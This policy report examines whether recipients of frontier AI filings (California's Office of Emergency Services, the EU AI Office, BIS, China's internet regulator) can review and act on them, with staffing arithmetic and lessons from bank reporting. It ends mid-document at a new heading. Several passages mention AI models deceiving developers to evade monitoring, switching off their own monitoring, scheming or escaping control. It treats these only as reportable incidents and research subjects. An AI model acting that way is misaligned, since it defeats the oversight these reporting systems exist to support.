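# Whether Government Agencies Can Read and Act on Frontier AI Disclosures

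## What frontier AI developers file, and who receives it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, China, the European Union, California and the US federal government have each required or tried to require these companies to send information about their models to a public body. A filing is any document a developer must send in this way, and the recipient is the body it goes to. A filing has an effect only if someone at the recipient reads it, understands it and has the means to act on it.

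Each law has its own test for who counts as a frontier developer. The two American texts use the amount of computation used to train a model. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, uses the same number. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one), so a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens of training data. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and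 applies its heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training reaches 10²⁵ operations. China has no computing threshold and bases its test on whether the public can use the service and whether the service could sway opinion.

The American threshold covers few companies. BIS put the number at between zero and 15 in September 2024. A year later, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had crossed the threshold. The latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had not, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A risky model can therefore fall outside the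 system. California's Department of Technology must report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions are still appropriate.

### Why governments ask

Outsiders can buy access to a released model and test it, but they cannot see a training run in progress, test results the developer kept private, or what a model did while only employees were using it. They also cannot tell how well the developer guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and use to run the model. The developer knows all of this, and a filing obligation is a way for the state to learn some of it without stationing inspectors at the company.

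Governments want the information for different purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued on military grounds that the government needed to know how many companies were building frontier models, how reliable and secure the models were, and what dangerous abilities the companies had found in them. It said this information would help the government judge which models the defence industry could safely use and where it had to invest or prepare. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), officials added that the filings would help them keep up with a fast-moving technology.

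The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the problem behind SB 53 as an evidence dilemma. Legislating early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed, so California requires disclosure first and expects to write better rules from what it learns.

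These filings have a weakness: the developer writes them. The company picks the tests, words the summary, and usually has more of the expertise needed to judge the results than the recipient does. Ziosi and colleagues accept this, so the second half of their formula is verification by government bodies. If the recipient cannot verify anything, the state has little more than the company's account of itself.

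### The kinds of filing

In China, interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 generally require a company to register a chatbot or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The filing includes a safety assessment that the company carries out itself, which covers matters such as where the training data came from and how the model answers a bank of test questions.

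A notice of a training run comes earlier, sometimes before the model exists. Under the BIS proposal, a company would have emailed the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have listed everything planned up to 15 October. Owners of large computing clusters, which BIS defined partly by a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, would also have filed. A cluster running at that peak performs 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The notice itself would have contained little detail. BIS would have learned more from the answers to its follow-up questions about the security of the training process, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities).

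Model documentation is a technical description of a model's architecture and training, including the data and amount of computation used. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU AI Office on request. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for that category, and must report serious incidents.

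In California, a developer publishes a transparency report on its own website before or at a model's launch. The report is easy to mistake for a filing, but the developer doesn't send it to anyone, and SB 53 gives no agency the job of reading it. It lists the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

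Large developers send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They do this every three months, unless they give written notice of another reasonable schedule. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A summary might discuss whether a coding model that employees use every day could get around the company's monitoring. The Legislature did not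 list what these summaries must contain, so one company may send two pages and another fifty.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days from discovery to file it with Cal OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear.

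The events that qualify, which SB 53 calls critical safety incidents, are fairly narrow:

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, without authorisation, where death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

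All but the last require actual harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar, higher than in earlier drafts of the bill, and warn that the state may learn less as a result. On a plain reading, if a model breaks into another company's servers, injures nobody and does modest damage, the developer must report the break-in only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

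### The four recipients

Cal OES is California's disaster agency, better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in January 2024. It is the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models across the whole EU, according to the OECD policy database's entry *EU AI Office* (2026).

| Recipient | Country | What developers file | Is filing a condition of launch? | In force in December 2026? |
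|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | United States (federal) | Quarterly notice of training runs and computing clusters, then answers to questions | No | No. Proposed in September 2024, never a final rule |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | China | Registration with a safety assessment | Yes, for covered public services | Yes |
| EU AI Office | European Union | Notification of models with systemic risk, documentation on request, serious incident reports | No | Yes |
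| Office of Emergency Services | United States (California) | Internal-use risk summaries, critical safety incident reports | No | Yes |

BIS collected this kind of information once, through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule would have made the survey quarterly. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, the date of the copy used for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It was meant to implement Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). BIS never issued a final rule.

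Cal OES takes both kinds of California filing through a secure online portal, linked from its public page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand California's incident reporting and let the state order a model shut down in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

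The launch column matters because launch rules affect whether anyone presses the regulator to process filings. Where a company cannot open its service until the regulator has dealt with the registration, a backlog costs the company money and somebody will complain. In the other three systems, a filing can sit unread while the model is on sale, and the developer has no reason to object.

### From filing to decision

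To use a filing, the recipient must receive it, store it, triage it, analyse it, follow up with the developer, and decide what to do.

To receive disclosures, an agency needs a working channel, and developers need a duty to file through it. BIS planned to receive notices by email, and Cal OES has a portal. In the EU, providers keep their technical documentation until the AI Office requests it, so the Office gets only what it thinks to ask for.

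Storing the filings is hard because the most useful ones would also do the most damage if they leaked. A candid account of how a company protects its weights, for example, would help anyone trying to steal them. In the Federal Register, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited public comment on how to collect and store it, which suggests that it had not yet decided. California exempts both kinds of filing from its public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Such limits also reduce the number of people who could help interpret the filings.

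Triage means sorting filings by urgency and importance before anyone analyses them in full. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send and may review those from members of the public, who can use the same portal. SB 53 has no rule on which to review first. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed triage among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation. The lack of a rule hardly matters with a handful of reports a year, but it matters a good deal when a serious incident brings in many reports at once and each needs more work.

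Analyzing these filings requires people who can tell a worrying result from a routine one. If a developer writes that its model gave testers only limited help with a biological weapon, the reader has to know what the testers tried, how persistently they tried it, and whether the company tested the model with its safeguards on or off. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its survey, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to answer. The proposal does not estimate how long BIS staff would need to read the answers.

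Following up means going back to the developer for answers, documents, access to the model, or an inspection. Under BIS's proposal, companies would have had 30 days to answer the first questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete response, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. In California, a developer may amend an incident report when it learns more, but SB 53 sets out no procedure for Cal OES to ask questions.

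The recipient's powers determine what counts as a decision. The Cyberspace Administration can withhold a registration, and the AI Office can seek a fine. Cal OES can pass an incident report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency, and from 2027 it must produce an annual report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed. BIS would mostly have made choices about defence supply. Taking no action also counts as a decision if someone chose it after reading the filing.

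For each of the four recipients, the question is where the process between filing and action stops. The failures look alike from outside, because in every case the developer files and nothing happens, but they need different remedies. A new power to demand answers will not help an office where nobody can evaluate them. Engineers can evaluate answers, but if they are not allowed to ask follow-up questions, their office will get little further than the first document.

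## How to check whether an agency can use what it receives

An outsider can check an agency by asking five questions, in the order a filing moves through the office. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government recipient needs: enough security to protect very sensitive information, technical competence, governance capacity (the resources and legal authority to respond) and independence. The questions turn that list into things a person can look up, and add a duty to read the filings and evidence of results, which the list omits.

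| Question | Where to look | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency review filings, or only receive them? | The verbs in the statute; published counts of filings received and reviewed | Filings pile up unread and no official has broken a rule |
| What follow-up powers has it, and can it act itself or only refer? | Statute and regulations; records of questions, orders and fines | The developer ignores a question, or the filing goes to another body that cannot act either |
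| Who reads, and could they spot a weak capability test? | Budget lines, job advertisements, staff lists, contracts with outside experts | Staff check that the form is complete and put it away |
| How does the agency store filings, who may see them, and can outside experts? | Security rules, audits, public-records law, sharing agreements | A leak, or a filing so well guarded that nobody qualified opens it |
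| What has changed because of a filing? | Annual statistics, enforcement decisions, new guidance, audits | The agency can count its filings but cannot name a decision that followed from one |

A statute proves that a power exists, but not that anyone has used it. A budget line shows money for posts and a job advertisement shows that the agency was trying to hire, but neither shows that a qualified person took the job. An audit is the best evidence because the auditor can look inside the office, though audits tend to happen only after a system has run for some time.

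### A duty to read

A check should start with the verbs in the statute. Under SB 53, whose text the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports. The same section requires Cal OES only to collect summaries of risk from internal use through a confidential channel and protect them, so an official could store every summary unopened without breaching that section.

Even "shall review" is a loose requirement, because the section sets no deadline or standard. A clerk who checks the date on a report has reviewed it, and so has an engineer who reconstructs the incident. A firmer duty would give the agency a fixed number of days and require a written finding. Without such a duty, an outsider has to rely on statistics, and needs the number of filings received as well as the number reviewed. California's annual report has to cover only the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed,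 so a year with a large backlog could look like a year with few incidents.

How quickly and completely an agency must read filings depends on what they are for. An agency that wants to follow trends can read a sample every few months, but one that is supposed to catch emergencies needs someone to look at every report the day it arrives. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) accordingly puts the policy goal first among the seven dimensions of its design framework.

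Someone also has to compare filings from different developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined covers a single organisation and what it controls. None requires anyone to combine reports from several developers or to compare their models. Suppose three developers each report one minor case of a model switching off its own monitoring. Each report looks routine alone, and only someone who has read all three will see that the problem extends across the industry.

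### Powers after reading

For each follow-up power, the checker should look for a deadline and a penalty if the developer refuses to answer or answers falsely. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary of the federal proposal, describes a duty to answer the bureau's questions. California's reporting section has no equivalent duty.

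A power also needs a sound legal basis. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI abilities, warned that the federal survey might not survive a legal challenge. The survey imposed a complex reporting duty with no end date, but the government had previously used the law behind it only for limited surveys of the defence industry. An agency unsure of its legal authority may hesitate to press a developer that has good lawyers.

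Some agencies can only refer cases to others, which is not necessarily a defect. The clearinghouse proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure* is designed to work this way. Its staff would identify the kind of risk each report concerned and send it to a working group led by an agency with the right expertise, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. This works only if the receiving agency has the power to act and knows that it is responsible for the case. For some risks, no such agency exists. *Coordinated Disclosure* gives models that act autonomously or deceive people as examples, and expects the clearinghouse to keep those cases until a suitable body takes them. Assessing an agency that can only refer cases therefore requires checking the powers of every body it refers them to.

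An agency can also have capacity without authority. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions in the *Mapping* survey have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Two of the eight already have bodies that could take such reports, an evaluation body in Canada and a financial supervisor in the United Arab Emirates. A check limited to staff and laboratories would not reveal that both countries lack a reporting duty.

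### Readers who can spot a weak test

Many of the important claims in a filing are negative, such as that the model cannot help make a weapon or break into a network. A developer may make such a claim because the model lacks the ability or because its testers did not try very hard. The wording is the same in both cases, so the reader has to work out which one applies.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, the same model can score very differently on the same task when testers use different elicitation methods. Under the standard, developers should therefore at least list the methods they used for each test. For agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, developers should also report the tools the model had, the environment it worked in and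 the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. They should also describe any extra training they gave the model for the test.

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed two of 40 hacking tasks. A qualified reader will ask how many attempts the model had at each task, whether it could run code, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Safeguards matter because a refusal counts as a failure but doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. If the model had one attempt at each task, no tools and active safeguards, its 5% score is very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of it, but an unqualified reader will accept the low score without asking about these conditions.

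A checker can test whether an agency can use what it receives by giving its staff one of the long reports that developers publish on their models and asking what they would want to know from the company. The test takes an afternoon and doesn't require sharing any confidential filings.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence, but they are public. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) usefully describes the people to look for. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and this one argued that a Google DeepMind model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. The reviewers advise putting the most experienced person in charge, ideally someone who has worked with safety cases before. Other members could come from safety engineering in older industries, AI risk modelling, or teams that build and run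 tests. Each then works separately, for example by reading the literature the developer cites or building a case against its conclusion. An agency that advertises only for policy officers is unlikely to do much of this.

The share of technical specialists an agency needs depends on its job. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, in high-risk industries. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself. Public bodies that mainly supervise private auditors can manage with more generalists.

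Hiring these people is difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that few fields compete harder for talent than AI. To show how many staff the work takes, it cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents. A government office with a wider remit and only a handful of engineers will have to leave most subjects uncovered.

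Competent readers also need something to judge a filing against, ideally threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a harm could come about, and benchmarks that track the relevant capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that work on AI threat models is still at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Part of a reader's job is therefore to say when a filing, however carefully written, cannot settle whether an AI system poses a risk.

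### Safe storage and outside readers

*Coordinated Disclosure* lists the fear that leaks would expose trade secrets and damage reputations among the main reasons companies withhold information from government. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of security incident reporting for AI agents that drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, adds that attackers may target the reporting process itself by stealing reports or submitting false ones.

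Secure handling is a procedure, and a checker can ask to see each step of it:

1. Sort by sensitivity. The agency defines its levels before the first filing arrives and assigns each document to one. A general account of an incident might go in the lowest level and a description of how a company guards its model weights in the highest. *Coordinated Disclosure* recommends collecting only the minimum needed to route a report, since nobody can steal from the agency what it never asked for.
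2. Encrypt the intake. The portal encrypts a filing on its way in and while it sits in storage, and confirms who sent it. Known senders could have an electronic signature, which would also let staff move their reports up the queue.
3. Limit access to those who need to know. Staff get permission for particular filings because of the work they are doing, whatever their rank.
4. Keep logs. The system records who opened, copied or forwarded each document, and someone outside the team reads those records regularly. If nobody reads them, the agency will learn of a misuse only after the damage.
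5. Exempt filings from public-records law. Otherwise a competitor could simply request them. An exemption closes that one route and does nothing about theft or a careless employee.
6. Write rules for sharing. These set out who may receive a filing, which parts of it, and who approves the transfer. In California, the Attorney General and Cal OES must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they pass on an incident report.

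Confidentiality can also bring in more information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems in other fields accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to file.

Each restriction on who can see a filing also reduces the number of experts who can read it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 people in a state could judge a test of biological risk. If the agency admits only government employees, eight remain. Requiring a security clearance cuts the number to four, and banning anyone who recently worked for a developer cuts it to two. If both are busy, the filing is secure but nobody can interpret it. *Coordinated Disclosure* acknowledges this trade-off, noting that more outside researchers find more problems but that each of them could also make a dangerous finding public.

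*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that those who receive reports may lack the expertise to analyse an incident in depth, and that privacy requirements and confidentiality agreements can stop anyone from sharing the logs with outside investigators who have it. Ordinary drafting can create the same problem, as California's statute shows. The statute puts a need-to-know limit on internal-use summaries. Its clause on passing documents to other public bodies covers incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns, but does not mention internal-use summaries or outside experts. A university biologist could probably read a summary only if Cal OES took her on in some capacity.

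Agencies can reduce the trade-off by sharing only part of a document with independent experts, which Kolt and colleagues call differential disclosure. Government gets everything, while the experts get the material on risks, harms and safeguards without the details of how the developer built the model. An incident report for the experts would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap, and that removing a company's name may not hide its identity, because readers can sometimes guess the developer from the tests it ran. Guessing would be fairly easy with only a few companies above the threshold.

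Another remedy is to clear experts in advance. Stein and colleagues suggest giving security clearances to people who examine the inner workings of highly capable models, and keeping a pool of accredited specialists whom the agency can appoint quickly under agreements it has already signed. An agency that starts this paperwork on the day of a serious incident will get its experts too late, so the checker should ask whether the agreements exist now and how many people have signed them.

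### Evidence that a filing changed something

A filing can lead to a fine or an order, but it can also lead a developer to repair a safeguard after a question from the agency, or officials to warn hospitals about a new kind of fraud. Much of this happens in private, so a lack of public results does not prove that the agency is idle. The agency can still publish numbers that identify nobody, such as how many filings it read within 30 days, how many led to questions and how many led to any change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds that current ways of turning private analysis into public accountability are inadequate, and suggests regular reports on trends or the release of part of the data.

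An agency can count its decisions only if staff record them. *Coordinated Disclosure* recommends adapting a method that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. Analysts consider factors such as a flaw's technical impact and how easily an attacker could automate its use, then choose one of four responses, ranging from "Track" to "Act". The label records the agency's decision, so an auditor can later compare it with what happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no equivalent standard exists for AI incidents. This makes it hard to compare how different bodies triage, because one agency may treat a case as urgent when another would consider it routine.

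It is harder to show that an agency's review caused a developer to make changes than to count what the agency did. A developer that tightens its security a month after filing may have already planned to do so. The best evidence is a dated record showing that the agency read a filing, asked about a particular weakness and then received an amended document that addressed it. The number of meetings held or letters sent measures only staff activity.

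A new reporting system should be given some time before it is judged. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for adverse event reporting, which healthcare uses to collect reports of harm, because many AI risks depend on context and may appear only after release. Such a system is useful because it shows patterns across many reports, and a first year with ten reports may show none. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends an investigative safety board to look for the root causes of significant incidents. The board's published findings would let outsiders see what the government had learned.

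### How many hours the work takes

A rough formula shows whether a team is large enough for its filings:

Hours = N × (t + q × a)

N is the number of filings a year, t is the number of hours needed to read one, q is the share that need follow-up, and a is the number of hours each follow-up takes.

A hypothetical agency receives 60 filings a year. Each takes 20 hours to read, one in five needs follow-up, and each follow-up takes 150 hours. The total is 60 × (20 + 0.2 × 150), or 3,000 hours a year. An analyst has perhaps 1,500 productive hours a year after leave, training and meetings, so the agency needs two analysts.

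Follow-up accounts for 1,800 of those hours. If the agency had no power to ask questions, the work would shrink to 1,200 hours and a single analyst could do it with time to spare. A small team may therefore be enough for an agency with weak powers, but a legislature that later adds a power to ask questions without adding staff will overload the team.

Suppose a serious incident brings in ten reports in one month that all need follow-up. They take 10 × (20 + 150), or 1,700 hours. The two analysts have 250 hours a month between them, so they would need about seven months if they did nothing else. Their normal filings already fill their time, so they will never finish the reports if they also keep up with those filings. A third analyst working only on the reports, for 125 hours a month, would clear them in about 14 months.

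Triage helps a lot during a surge. Analysts can read all ten reports in 200 hours, which fits into the first month if routine filings wait. Following up only the two worst cases takes another 300 hours, and they finish by the end of the second month. This works only if they choose the right two, so a surge is when the agency depends most on expert readers.

#### Why delays grow before the team is full

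The formula gives a yearly total and hides the delays within the year. Reports arrive irregularly. Staff cannot save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one, and the busier the office is on average, the fewer spare hours it has for clearing a backlog. A simple result from the mathematics of queues shows how sharply this affects waiting:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reports the office can handle in a month, λ is the number that arrive in an average month, and W is the average time in months that a report spends in the office, from arrival to completion. For an office that can handle ten a month:

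| Reports arriving per month | Average time in the office | Average number in the office at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 1 |
| 8 | 15 days | 4 |
| 9 | 30 days | 9 |
| 9.5 | 60 days | 19 |

Going from five reports a month to nine less than doubles the work but makes the delay five times as long. At nine a month, an office would take twice as long to deal with an incident report as California gives the developer to file it. At ten, the backlog grows without limit. An agency that expects emergencies therefore needs staff who look underused in ordinary months. Stein and colleagues make the same point about auditors of advanced AI, and propose either keeping spare capacity or drawing on a pool of outside experts.

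#### What the arithmetic assumes

The workload formula uses averages and treats analysts' hours as interchangeable. A cybersecurity specialist cannot cover for a biologist, so an agency may have enough hours in total but too few in a particular specialty. The formula also leaves out lawyers, managers and the people who run the secure systems. It treats q as fixed, but a hurried reader will notice fewer problems and so find less to follow up, which can make an overworked office appear to have its work under control.

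The queue result assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely, and that one team takes all reports from a single line. Real incidents violate the first assumption because one serious event produces several reports at once, which makes waits longer than the result predicts.

N is the hardest number to predict because it depends on what people count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. They also note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A law that also covered near misses would raise N, perhaps by a lot. Vague definitions also raise N, according to *Coordinated Disclosure*, because companies that fear liability will report too much.

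A channel open to the public can also fill with worthless reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which envisions both people and AI agents filing reports, calls for ways to filter them out and for methods of analysis that can scale with the volume. But closing the public channel would be a mistake. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

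### Where researchers differ on what a recipient needs

Estimates of how many staff an agency needs vary widely. *Coordinated Disclosure* gives its clearinghouse 15 full-time staff and about $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. If each person works 1,500 hours a year, the staff has 22,500 hours in total, which is 225 hours per report for 100 reports and 22.5 for 1,000. The hypothetical agency above spends 50 hours on an average filing, so at that rate 15 people could plausibly handle a few hundred reports. With 1,000 reports, they could read each one and send it on but do little else, even if all 15 worked on reports.

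Stein and colleagues think that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of auditing staff. They took the number of people in comparable American regulators and scaled it to the size of the advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Staffing AI oversight like medical devices would take 100 to 200 people, like aviation 600 to 900, and like nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The estimates vary widely depending on the regulator chosen for comparison, and Stein and colleagues call them a first, simplistic estimate. They also estimate that examining a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors, which is perhaps more useful to an agency planning its follow-up. Twelve people working on a threat for only one month would use 1,500 hours, ten times the figure for a follow-up in the invented case.

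Most of the gap comes from the different jobs the proposals assign. The clearinghouse sorts reports and leaves investigation to other agencies, whereas the auditors in *Public vs Private Bodies* test models themselves. If a legislature gives an agency only a clearinghouse's budget, the agency won't be able to produce an auditor's findings.

Researchers also disagree about whether filings should go to one office or several. *Coordinated Disclosure* favours one, so that people who find a dangerous ability know whom to tell and companies deal with a single set of forms. Kolt and colleagues think specialised bodies may be better placed, with one receiving cybersecurity information and another biosecurity information. CSET calls for a federated framework and blames the lack of one for fragmented and inconsistent reporting in healthcare. *Coordinated Disclosure* proposes one intake office with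 several specialist agencies behind it, which seems the better compromise because separate offices would make it harder to notice a pattern that crosses subjects.

Researchers disagree more sharply about how much government should rely on filings at all. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) want governments to build their own capacity to measure AI, using public research data and tests of products that any customer can buy. Their model is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They explicitly do not ask for privileged access to company information. Clark worked at Anthropic, which would have had to grant such access, but the proposal has merits. Officials who run tests learn how tests go wrong, and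 they depend less on what developers choose to tell them. However, they could not test a model that only the developer's employees use, which is the case California's internal-use summaries are meant to cover. By contrast, *The Closing Window* proposes mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

Others would leave most of the reading to private specialists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports evaluators who work inside the developers, with government as a backstop for serious concerns that the company's board or another oversight body has failed to resolve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of assurance for independent auditors and examines the risks of letting the audited company pay. Stein and colleagues would have private firms check governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies took a direct part in the most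 safety-critical tests of models. If private evaluators did the routine reading, the agency would receive far fewer filings, but nearly all of them would need follow-up and would concern disputes that the company had failed to settle internally. The agency could then manage with a small team, provided its members were experts with the power to overrule a developer.

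## What happened to mandatory filings in finance, medicine and aviation

Governments collected reports from companies long before they asked AI developers for any. In the United States, banks have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s, medical device makers report patient injuries, and chemical plants reported their security arrangements to the government for 16 years. Auditors, inspectors general and journalists have since examined several of the agencies that received these reports. Their findings can be used to test the common complaint that nobody reads mandatory reports when agencies have too few staff.

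The complaint holds up fairly well for bank reports, but a shortage of readers was not always the problem. A medical regulator accepted reports in a form that hid a pattern, and a financial regulator read several good warnings and misunderstood them. Two of the five cases are not strictly mandatory filings, because the warnings to the financial regulator came mostly from outsiders and pilots file their reports voluntarily. Both still show what agency staff did with the information they received.

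### Bank reports and the people who search them

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury demand reports from banks, casinos and other businesses that handle money. A Treasury bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), receives them. A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious activity report, or SAR, when a transaction may involve a crime.

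About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and they sent 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Filers sent 2.3 million in 2019, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. At ten minutes each, reading the 2025 SARs would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 people working 2,000 hours a year. FinCEN supplied about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other customers that year.

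FinCEN copes by keeping the reports in a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search through FinCEN's search tool. Some federal agencies also search the reports through their own systems. Together, the agencies made more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name and see what banks have reported, but a suspicious activity report about someone no investigator has heard of may sit unread for years.

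Only rough figures exist for how many SARs lead to anything. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS-CI), 11.7% of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank filing, usually a SAR. The FBI's figures for five of its programmes total about 20,000 SARs that named subjects of its investigations, or 0.4% of a year's SARs. Other agencies also use SARs, so the true share must be higher. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports, so FinCEN would struggle to calculate that share and cannot tell banks comprehensively which of their filings were useful.

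Critics emphasize the low numbers. Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a Cato Institute commentary, that the Act doesn't work. The 28.7 million figure matches the sum of all the report types in FinCEN's table, and most of those reports are routine cash reports. The 275 figure probably covers only IRS-CI, the one agency for which FinCEN gives the share of investigations that began with a filing. If so, it leaves out every case in which a filing helped an investigation already under way.

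GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) properly measures the unread share for one type of report. It compares the 167 million cash reports that institutions filed from 2014 to 2023 with logs of who had opened them. Law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's portal. For 2023, GAO also had logs from several agencies' own systems, and found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten-year total that year.

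Agencies may also open a report without using it. They opened 52% of the reports that listed more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3% of all reports. Those long lists match many searches by name, and some officials told the auditors that they are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches. Counts of opened reports can also understate use, since an investigator may download a report once and pass it to several colleagues.

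SARs are probably more useful than cash reports because, as Department of Homeland Security officials pointed out to GAO, most cash reports record lawful business. The cash reports show how a poorly drafted rule can overwhelm a recipient with filings. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the filings in every year since 2014. FinCEN had data on access to the reports but used user surveys and other measures instead to judge whether the reports were useful.

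GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) had already found that the reports were "not widely used" and that their potential for investigators was unknown.

FinCEN also runs a much smaller channel with better results. Its Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud get their money back. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million, and its partners froze half of that. Staff know what to do with a referral, unlike with a typical SAR, because it identifies a victim and a payment to trace.

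### Stapler injuries that doctors could not see

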